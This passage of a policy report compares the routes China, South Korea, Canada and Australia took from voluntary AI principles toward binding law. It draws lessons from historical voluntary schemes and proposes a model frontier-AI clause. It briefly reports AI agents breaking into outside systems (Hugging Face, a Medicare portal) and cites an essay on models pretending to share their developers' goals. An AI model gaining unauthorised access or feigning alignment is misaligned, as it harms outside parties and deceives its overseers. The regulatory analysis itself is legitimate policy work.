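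That limit has since moved. Illinois added an audit requirement within ten months of SB 53's signing. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's proposed Assure Act would require outside audits and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (7 December 2026). If it passes, California will get outside audits in 2027 at the earliest, at least a year after SB 1047 would have required them.

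## China, South Korea, Canada and Australia: four other orders of events

China, Australia and South Korea each published voluntary AI principles between June 2019 and December 2020. China had binding rules for some AI products within three years, South Korea had a general AI law in force after five years, and Australia was still planning one after seven years. Canada introduced a bill before it had any code for companies and, like Australia, had no general AI law in December 2026.

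### China: narrow rules first

In June 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight governance principles for AI, including fairness, privacy and controllability. It added a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021. Neither text carried penalties. Before the norms came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had already published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and binding rules on four subjects followed.

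| Subject | Rules apply from | Months since the 2019 principles | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | 33 | Register influential algorithms with the CAC; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | 43 | Label realistic fakes; tell users to get consent from people whose face or voice they edit |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | 50 | Use lawful training data; obey state limits on content; pass a security assessment before offering influential services to the public |
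| Labelling | September 2025 | 75 | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata |

The CAC could move quickly because earlier cybersecurity and data laws had given it powers over online services, so it didn't need a legislative vote. Its speed is therefore better evidence about those powers than about the effect of publishing principles first.

Narrow rules let the regulator act on a specific complaint without first defining AI or ranking all its uses by risk. For example, the rules on recommendation algorithms required delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigned their orders. The CAC drafted its synthetic media rules in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. The EU's AI Act had transparency duties on similar subjects, but according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), they began to apply only in August 2026, 43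 months after the Chinese rules did.

China moved quickly to regulate generative AI, but it weakened the rules before finalizing them. The April 2023 draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version, issued three months later, only required them to take effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempted models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. Officials made these changes to give Chinese developers room to catch up with American ones, not because of a voluntary code.

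China's generative AI rules only partly cover frontier safety risks. Unlike Britain and the US federal government, China requires a security assessment before a company offers an influential AI service to the public. But the assessment mostly concerns the text and images that a model produces. The national standard behind it lists 31 risks, mainly illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination and violations of others' rights, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% on test questions that a model should refuse. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. If an unreleased Chinese model hacked an outside company, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the generative AI rules would probably not apply, because they exempt unreleased models. Cybersecurity and criminal law would still apply.

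China is still at the framework stage on loss of control. A government-backed safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the risk but is not binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 provides for better monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no detailed new duties. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the industry ministry had counted nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising ethics reviews in several cities. Most Chinese AI standards are recommendations.

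The general law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer reference to legislation for the healthy development of AI. It gave no reason in the plan. A general law would have to settle who is liable for harm, how copyright applies to training data and which ministry is in charge. The CAC could largely avoid these questions in its narrow rules. On 3 November 2026, at a press conference on the new five-year plan, the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law, 89 months after the first principles.

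### South Korea: a general law with a grace period

South Korea's science ministry published national AI ethics standards in December 2020. Members of the National Assembly had started introducing AI bills that summer, so the standards did not delay the first drafts. A merged bill cleared a subcommittee in February 2023. It would have allowed new AI products first and regulated them afterwards, and the national human rights commission and civic groups objected. The bill expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

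The next Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, during a crisis over the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol. Ministers said the law would give companies certainty and help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers. The Act passed 48 months after the ethics standards and took effect 61 months after them, on 22 January 2026.

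The Act imposes three main groups of duties. Companies with "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results. Companies with generative AI must tell users about it and label what it produces. Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

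That last duty comes closest to frontier safety. The detailed rules limit it to models that meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are, and when the Act took effect the ministry said that no model yet met them all. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year. After that, a developer that neglects its safety duty can be fined only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The lag from the ethics standards to the first possible fine is therefore at least 73 months.

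Speakers at an event held by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presented South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment during the first-year grace period as a reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has to comply with laws of this kind, so its approval is weak evidence that the approach protects anyone. Bordoloi (2026), in *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws*, worried that the Act could stifle AI development. A $20,000 fine seems unlikely to hold back a frontier developer, though the paperwork may burden a small Korean start-up.

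The grace period would be more useful if companies knew what they were preparing for. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, said it was unclear who owed which duties, and that people harmed by an AI system acting on its own had no adequate procedure for assigning blame or getting redress. Four months earlier, industry had raised the problem of deciding what counts as high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The follow-up amendments that took effect that July dealt with other subjects, including a preference for AI products in public purchasing and support for people who have difficulty using AI.

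Legislators are also trying to fill the gap on frontier safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues consider the Act's provisions inadequate for models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and their bill would let the state designate and manage such models. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the law, for example by exempting simple photo corrections from labelling.

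South Korea's history shows little sign that the standards displaced legislation. The Assembly was drafting bills before the standards appeared and kept drafting them afterwards, and the main dispute was over how far the law should favour industry. The country now has a general law, but so far developers risk little by breaking it.

### Canada: a bill, a stopgap and no law

Canada's government began with legislation, introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for companies. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, and publish a plain description of the system. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached 5% of worldwide revenue or C$25 million, whichever was greater. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later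 regulations, which made its scope hard to judge.

ChatGPT appeared five months later, and the bill had no provisions written for general-purpose models. The government also expected the bill's duties to apply no earlier than 2025. In September 2023 it therefore published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, explicitly to cover the time before the Act would apply. Signatories, including the Canadian developer Cohere, promised to assess risks, test their systems before release, and monitor them for harm afterwards.

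Bill C-27 had been pending for about 15 months when the code was released, and it lasted about 15 months more. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended C-27 and every other unfinished government bill.

The code probably had almost no part in this. Two months after publishing it, the minister sent the committee long amendments that added duties for general-purpose models, which a government looking for an excuse to stop would have been unlikely to do. The committee then spent much of 2024 on the privacy part of the bill, where the parties disagreed about a proposed tribunal. Opposition members had asked to separate the AI part, and critics complained that the government had consulted too few people before introducing it. The EU also had to add general-purpose models to its AI Act halfway through, but it finished the Act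 before its 2024 elections.

The code may have mattered more after the bill died. It had no expiry date, so the stopgap stayed in place after Canada lost the law it was meant to precede. But Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, gave other reasons for being in no hurry to replace the bill, and did not rely on the code. He said that Canada should put less weight on warnings and regulation, and that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. Britain's business secretary made a similar argument about foreign developers in December 2026.

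Canada has since returned to legislation, but on narrower subjects. In June 2026 the government introduced an AI strategy, a bill to keep children under 16 off social media, and a new privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Neither bill is a general law on AI. In September Solomon promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). A week later, speaking about AI safety, he described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

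Provinces have started to act as well. Saskatchewan introduced a bill in November that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. Kervin (2026) reported in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* that the province calls it Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI.

### Australia: two reversals in a year

| Date | Event | Months since the principles |
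|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Government publishes eight voluntary ethics principles | 0 |
| September 2024 | Government issues a voluntary standard and proposes compulsory guardrails | 58 |
| December 2025 | National AI Plan drops the guardrails | 73 |
| July 2026 | Prime minister promises mandatory AI standards | 80 |
| November 2026 | Government adds duties for frontier developers | 84 |
| Early 2027 | Bill due | At least 86 |

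The principles had not changed practice much by 2024. Allens' *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024) cites a government-backed index in which 78% of organisations believed their AI systems followed the principles but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Surveys that ask companies whether they comply with a voluntary framework may therefore overstate compliance.

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard together with a proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings. Corrs' *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* traces both to a consultation that began in June 2023. Each had ten guardrails on matters such as risk management, testing, human control and record-keeping. They differed mainly in the tenth guardrail. The voluntary version asks companies to consult the people affected, while the mandatory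 version would require them to demonstrate that they comply. The law firm newsletter Conventus Law described the voluntary standard as an interim measure that would smooth the later move to mandatory rules. This plan for turning voluntary guardrails into binding ones was more detailed than most others in AI policy.

The Australian Government also made an unusually blunt case for a law. Its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* said consultations had shown that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

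Labor won a larger majority in May 2025, but Ed Husic, the minister who had developed the guardrails, lost his post. His successor, Tim Ayres, told a conference in August that the government would take its time because "regulation requires precision" and he wanted to watch what other countries did, Startup Daily reported. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had just recommended pausing the guardrails and treating AI-specific laws as a last resort.

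The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 confirmed that Australia would have no separate AI act and would not impose the guardrails (MinterEllison, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called the decision "a major reversal". The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* argued that existing laws were strong and largely neutral about technology, and that relying on them was flexible and used regulators' expertise. A Treasury review had found that consumers had the same protections for AI products as for others. That finding supports leaving consumer law alone, but it is little evidence about the dangers of a frontier model.

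Neither displacement nor selection explains this well. Ministers cited mainly existing law as their reason, and voluntary guidance only secondarily. They had also just won an election, so they could hardly say that no law would pass. A new minister and greater concern about productivity are more likely causes. The voluntary standard may have made it easier to drop the guardrails, because the government still had something to offer, but there is no direct evidence for this.

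The new position lasted seven months. In March 2026, the Australian Government (2026) was still telling a Senate inquiry that existing laws were the foundation, and it said its new AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national standards that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", with a bill early in 2027. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese), he argued that Australia could set terms because AI companies need its land and energy, but only until they had built what they wanted. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) called the change a course correction.

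The July plan was mostly about issues other than dangerous models. Albanese wanted data centres to add at least as much energy to the grid as they used, and artists to control the use of their work in AI training. When state and federal leaders discussed the laws in August, National Cabinet's communiqué focused on data centres' energy, water and land.

Australia's frontier duties followed an accident. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), OpenAI told the government three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox. On 10 November Albanese announced that frontier developers would have to keep their models secure at every stage, identify and reduce major risks, report cyber incidents, allow independent assessment,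 publish a safety framework, and adjust as standards change. A new regulator could impose large penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The institute would therefore test models without having to punish anyone.

The delay may therefore have produced a stronger proposal. The 2024 guardrails had no separate duty to report incidents to the government, and the Medicare breach made that duty hard to oppose. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said mandatory reporting would ensure that the government heard immediately when AI "goes rogue", according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. But the government has so far only announced these measures. The review of the breach recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory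 reporting and criminal penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), although Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

Australia's plan will also test the British argument that a country with a binding law would lose access to frontier models. Australia has a smaller market than Britain and no frontier developer, yet OpenAI responded by offering to work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if companies also train models in Australia. If she is right, a country needs something that developers want before it can regulate them effectively, and Australia's land and sunlight may give it more leverage than Britain has from its customers.

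### Order, elections and the size of the bill

| | China | South Korea | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | June 2019 | December 2020 | September 2023 | November 2019 |
| General AI law applies | None yet | January 2026 | None; bill lost in January 2025 | None; bill due in early 2027 |
| Months from framework to general law | 90 so far | 61 | 39 so far | 85 so far |
| Binding safety duties for frontier developers | Security assessment before public release, mostly about content | Risk management and incident response for the largest models, with fines suspended | None specific to AI | Announced |

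The order of events is a poor guide to these outcomes. China, South Korea and Australia started with principles at about the same time but got very different results. Canada started with a bill and has achieved the least, though it even counts as framework-first by the usual definition because the bill never became law. Four cases are too few to rule out a modest effect of order, particularly since each government chose its starting point for its own reasons.

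China's political system explains the speed of its narrow rules better than the delay of its general law. The CAC could issue rules without winning a vote, and no opposition party could block them. But under the same system, China has not passed a general AI law in seven and a half years, so party competition can't be the only thing that delays such laws.

Election timing mattered in all three democracies. South Korea and Canada each lost a bill at the end of a parliament. The new South Korean Assembly passed a replacement within seven months because both main parties wanted one, while Canada's new government had changed its mind about regulation. In Australia the same party stayed in power but dropped its plan under a new minister. An election seems to stop an AI law only if the people who take over afterwards don't want it.

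The breadth of a bill is the best-supported explanation for whether it passes, because broad and narrow proposals can be compared within a single country. China regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI while its general AI law stalled. Australia made it a crime in August 2024 to share sexual deepfakes without consent, but never introduced a bill for its broader guardrails. Canada tied its AI rules to a privacy reform, and neither passed. South Korea, the exception, passed a broad law partly by keeping the penalties very low.

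Governments can pass narrow rules quickly only for harms that officials have already noticed, which is why China regulated deepfakes early but still has few rules on the dangers an unreleased model might pose. Australian officials noticed those dangers when an AI agent got into the Medicare portal. Australia's proposed duties for frontier AI are narrow enough to pass quickly on their own, but the government plans to put them in the same bill as its rules on data centres and copyright.

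## Ways to make a voluntary commitment lead to a binding duty

Canada's voluntary code for generative AI outlasted the bill it was meant to precede. A government can avoid this by deciding at the start how the voluntary stage will end. It can set a date or a target, give ministers the power to make the rules binding later, or make compliance a condition of something companies already want, such as public money.

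### Do voluntary schemes work better under a threat?

In 2015 the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, published *Using regulation as a last resort*, a comparison of 161 voluntary schemes, just over half of them from EU countries. The researchers gave each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three criteria: whether it met its targets, how ambitious the targets were compared with the policy goal, and how many companies took part. They multiplied the scores as well as averaging them, because failing on one criterion can ruin a scheme. For example, a scheme with ambitious targets that its few members all meet scores 1, 1 and 0, which gives an average of 0.67 but a product of 0.

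Of the 161 schemes, 82% scored low on at least one criterion. Low ambition was the most common weakness, found in 78% of the schemes assessed for it. Among schemes that ran alongside other policies, such as taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% had no low scores on the criteria assessed, compared with 8% of the rest.

The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that threats work. The 8% group includes schemes for which the researchers had no information about threats. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had data on all three criteria, and a scheme assessed on only one has fewer chances to fail. Governments may also threaten laws mainly on subjects they already supervise closely. The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation, so it had a stake in the result, although three outside academics reviewed a draft. The figures also measure whether schemes work, not whether a law follows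 when they fail.

### A trigger: the carmakers' agreement of 1998

The European carmakers' agreement on carbon dioxide is a good test of that second question because the threat of a law was in writing. In 1996, EU environment ministers wanted new cars to average 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1997, the carmakers' lobby, ACEA, offered 155 grams, 9.5% below the 1995 level, and the European Commission rejected this as business as usual.

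*Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) uses the archives of ACEA and the French carmaker PSA to reconstruct what happened next. Governments set a deadline of March 1998, after which the Commission would propose a binding directive. At a workshop that February, the Commission presented options including financial penalties and trade bans, and made clear it would accept nothing above 140 grams. Carmakers also feared the European Parliament, which favoured 90 grams and could amend a directive but not a voluntary agreement. Three weeks after the workshop, ACEA offered 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25%. The concession was larger than it looks, because the earlier offer of 155 grams used an older test and would have been about 169 grams on the new one.

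In its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999), the European Commission threatened to propose a law if carmakers missed the 2008 target or made too little progress by 2003, unless it was satisfied that they were not to blame. The Commission itself would judge whether they were to blame, and any proposal would still have needed the approval of Parliament and the member states.

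The 2003 checkpoint was also too easy. Carmakers were supposed to reach 165 to 170 grams by then, starting from 186.5 in 1995. Steady progress towards 140 would have brought them to about 158. They could pass the checkpoint having made less than half of the cut, with only five years left. Milor reports that in 2005 the campaign group Transport & Environment put the reduction at 11.8%, which works out at about 164 grams. Carmakers were far behind on the final target, but the checkpoint gave the Commission little reason to act.

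| Date | Event | Months since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | ACEA commits to 140 grams by 2008 | 0 |
| February 1999 | Commission accepts and states its threat | 7 |
| February 2007 | Commission announces that it will legislate | 103 |
| April 2009 | EU adopts binding limits | 129 |
| January 2012 | First limits apply | 162 |
| January 2015 | Limits cover all new cars | 198 |

New cars in the EU emitted an average of about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008. The 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams for 2015, gave each carmaker its own target, and imposed a charge for every gram above that target. New cars met the 130-gram average two years early in laboratory tests, but the gap between those tests and emissions on the road grew.

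The archives strengthen the case that the voluntary agreement displaced a directive. The Commission had options for a directive in February 1998 and put them aside when ACEA offered 140 grams. The EU regulated other exhaust pollutants by directive that year, and Parliament tightened those standards. But member states had twice rejected a carbon dioxide tax on cars, and the Commission's industry department had favoured a voluntary deal from the start. Milor thinks the Commission would also have proposed 140 grams in a directive. If so, and if Parliament would not have made the target stricter, the agreement mainly deprived the EU of the means to enforce it.

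The threat of a law worked better before the agreement than after it. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, companies sign because a law might cost them more, and they face a similar calculation after signing. If keeping a promise costs a company 6 and a law would cost it 10, the company has a financial reason to keep its promise only while it thinks the chance of a law is above 60%. If the law is ten years away, that reason is even weaker. A credible trigger therefore needs an early checkpoint, a measure that companies can't dispute, and a consequence that takes effect unless legislators vote to stop it.

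### Funding terms: the recombinant DNA guidelines

A government can also enforce a framework by making compliance a condition of funding it already provides. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended safety measures matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

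*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the guidelines first bound only NIH-supported research. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded, and could enforce them against grant recipients without a new law. Private companies did not have to comply, though most did. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978 that researchers could avoid the guidelines by taking private money.

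Congress tried to close this gap. A Senate bill in 1977 and a House bill in 1978 got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. Zimmerman says in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee staff note, that hardly anyone in government disputed the safety standards themselves. The 1977 bills stalled because they contained so much administrative detail that members kept amending it. Universities also lobbied for federal law to override stricter local rules, and environmental groups opposed the override. The guidelines were therefore not the main obstacle to a law, though industry's voluntary compliance may have made one seem less urgent.

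The lack of a statute seems to have done very little harm. Nobody has linked an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research from those years, and by 1978 the guidelines looked unnecessarily strict. The NIH relaxed them several times, and in July 1981 exempted work with the strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used. A rigid law from 1977 might have slowed research for years without making anyone safer, though legislators could not have known this at the time. If the danger had been as great as some scientists feared, one careless company outside the guidelines could have caused a disaster. The good outcome is better evidence that the hazard was small than that funding terms were enough to control it.

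Scientists kept the guidelines binding even after estimates of the risk had fallen. In 1981 two scientists proposed turning them into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Funding terms are credible only if the recipient needs the money. A university biologist in 1976 could hardly work without federal grants, but frontier AI developers raise most of their money from private investors and customers. Government contracts give officials some influence over these developers, though a company could give up a contract more easily than a biologist could give up a grant.

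### Reserve powers

A *reserve power* is authority that a legislature grants for ministers to use later. Britain's Equality Act of April 2010 let ministers require employers with at least 250 staff to publish the difference between men's and women's pay, with fines of up to £5,000. The UK Government said it would use the power only if voluntary reporting had made too little progress, and not before April 2013.

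The government that took office in May 2010 chose to keep waiting. It promised to review voluntary reporting every year and not to activate, amend or repeal the power in the meantime, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Government publishes equality strategy*. Almost 300 employers joined its voluntary scheme on equality at work, but only about 3% were known to have published pay gap figures.

In March 2015, Parliament passed a law that gave ministers 12 months to use the power. They missed that deadline too, by more than ten months. The UK Government's *The Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations 2017* (2017) dates from 6 February 2017 and took effect that April, 84 months after the Equality Act.

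Compliance with the gender pay gap reporting duty was 99.3% in the first year, according to the Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023). It fell to 64.1% when the regulator suspended enforcement in 2020 because of the pandemic, and recovered to 97.5% the following year. The pandemic probably explains some of the fall, but the figures still suggest that enforcement matters even after companies have learned how to comply. Two studies found that the duty narrowed the pay gap by 14% to 19% in firms just above the size threshold, though by holding back men's pay.

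A reserve power lets ministers impose a duty without passing a new act, but doesn't require them to do so. The British power would have been more credible if Parliament had set a test for sufficient progress, such as half of large employers reporting by April 2013, and had asked an independent body to check whether it was met.

### Expiry dates, compulsory data and published promises

An *expiry date* forces legislators to return to a subject. Zimmerman's note describes a bill that would have applied the recombinant DNA guidelines to everyone, with inspections and fines of $5,000, but only for two years. Congressional committees would have started reviewing the controls after 12 to 18 months. The time limit suited a hazard that scientists were still learning about, because mistakes in the law would not have been permanent. The bill never passed, so we don't know how well it would have worked.

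An expiry date on a voluntary code pushes companies towards a binding duty only if something they like less, such as a stricter rule already enacted, takes effect automatically when the code ends. If nothing replaces the code, companies are free of even their promises. Opponents of a temporary law can similarly win by waiting for it to expire.

Compulsory data collection requires companies to report their results but lets them decide how to meet a goal. The carmakers' agreement began without it, and ACEA gave the Commission totals for the whole industry, partly because German makers of large cars feared being singled out. In 2000 the EU required member states to collect emissions data on new cars, which allowed the 2009 regulation to set a target for each carmaker. For the data to be useful, officials need figures for each company, a way to check them, and penalties for failing to report.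 They also need a measure that reflects the real harm, and the laboratory tests for cars became steadily worse at this.

A law can also make a company's published promise enforceable, as California's SB 53 does for AI safety policies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used its general power over deceptive business practices to enforce such promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted a binding order, which became final in 2012. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The penalty took so long because the FTC generally can't fine a company for the first broken promise. Enforcement of this kind requires promises specific enough that a violation can be identified, and limits on how easily a company can withdraw them.

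### If-then commitments

Supporters of company safety policies have their own plan for moving from promises to law. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, set it out in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Like most of these policies, an *if-then commitment* requires protections if a model has a dangerous capability. It adds a promise to delay the model if those protections are not ready.

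Karnofsky calls the dangerous capability a *tripwire*. In his main example, a model can guide a malicious non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be a better than 10% chance of success for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is unlikely to manage the real task. Because tests can miss abilities, the developer should add protections when a model gets close to the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

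The idea appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away can accept the commitment because it requires little beyond testing until then. Karnofsky expected companies to experiment for a year or two before standards bodies and outside auditors became more involved. Governments could then regulate based on what had worked, perhaps from late 2026. He wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

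The plan specifies what would trigger a company's protections but not what would trigger legislation. Nothing obliges governments to act after two years, and companies can revise their promises in the meantime.

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the February 2026 revision of its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that binding commitments had proved harder to get right than he had thought. Anthropic had added protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that a model's risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Around a tripwire, there can therefore be a wide range of cases where a company can't prove that a model is safe and a government can't prove that it is dangerous.

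Thresholds can also discourage developers from declaring that they have reached them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic had this incentive because a declaration would have required very costly protections or even a pause. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that models have already met or nearly met conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Some of those conditions may have been poor measures of danger, but anyone who wrote them would presumably have expected at least a public decision about whether to continue.

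### A clause for frontier AI

A law could combine several of these devices. The voluntary 30-day review in the US order of June 2026 offers a starting point. An illustrative clause might read:

1. Until 1 January 2028, a developer may choose whether to give the national testing institute 30 days with a frontier model before release.
2. From that date, no developer may release a frontier model in this country without doing so.
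3. From the day this law passes, a developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours if one of its models enters an outside system without permission, even during a test.
4. If a developer releases a frontier model without giving the institute its 30 days, or misses a report, paragraph 2 applies to that developer immediately.
5. The regulator decides which models count as frontier models and reviews the definition every six months.
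6. A court may fine a developer that breaks paragraph 2 or 3 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Only a new law can postpone the date in paragraph 2.

The clause needs as many votes as any other law, so it doesn't help a government without a majority. It may be easier to pass than an immediate duty, because developers who already cooperate would notice little change before 2028. Legislators could still postpone the date, as the EU did with its high-risk AI duties six days before they would have applied. But they would have to vote publicly to do so, whereas the Commission could avoid carrying out its threat to the carmakers by doing nothing.

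The clause requires no signature, so companies can't avoid it by refusing to sign. A developer can refuse testing once, after which testing becomes mandatory for it. The trigger applies to each developer separately, so a careful company isn't bound by a careless one's conduct, and no company can avoid the duty because the industry average is good, as carmakers could. The clause is weaker against a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use, because paragraph 2 covers only releases. A missed report also triggers the duty only if someone finds out about it, so the law would need to protect whistleblowers.

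Paragraph 5 leaves the definition of a frontier model to the regulator because any definition will go out of date, and a fixed limit on computing power would probably do so quickly. The recombinant DNA guidelines worked similarly from 1978, when the NIH began publishing proposed changes at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed them in public. The Montreal Protocol's members can likewise tighten its limits without a new treaty. The clause also avoids some of the trouble with tripwires, because the duty to allow testing doesn't depend on proof that a model is dangerous. But the institute could find a serious danger and have no power to stop the release. Adding that power would bring back the question of how much evidence is enough.

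The clause is most vulnerable when one country acts alone, since developers might withhold their models, as British ministers fear. The carmakers' case shows that a government with a large market can impose terms on foreign companies. According to Milor, the Commission told Japanese and Korean carmakers to accept the 140-gram target or face a directive. They argued for a weaker target, but the Council of the European Union (2008) records that both groups adopted 140 grams in 1999, with a deadline of 2009. The EU or the United States could probably do the same with AI developers. A smaller country has less to bargain with, particularly if the developers' own government supports them.

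Such a country could make paragraph 2 take effect only once two other large markets have adopted similar duties, just as many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications. Developers would then have fewer places to go, but each government would have a reason to wait for the others. A latest start date, such as January 2030, would limit the wait, but the country would risk acting alone if the others had not adopted similar duties by then.
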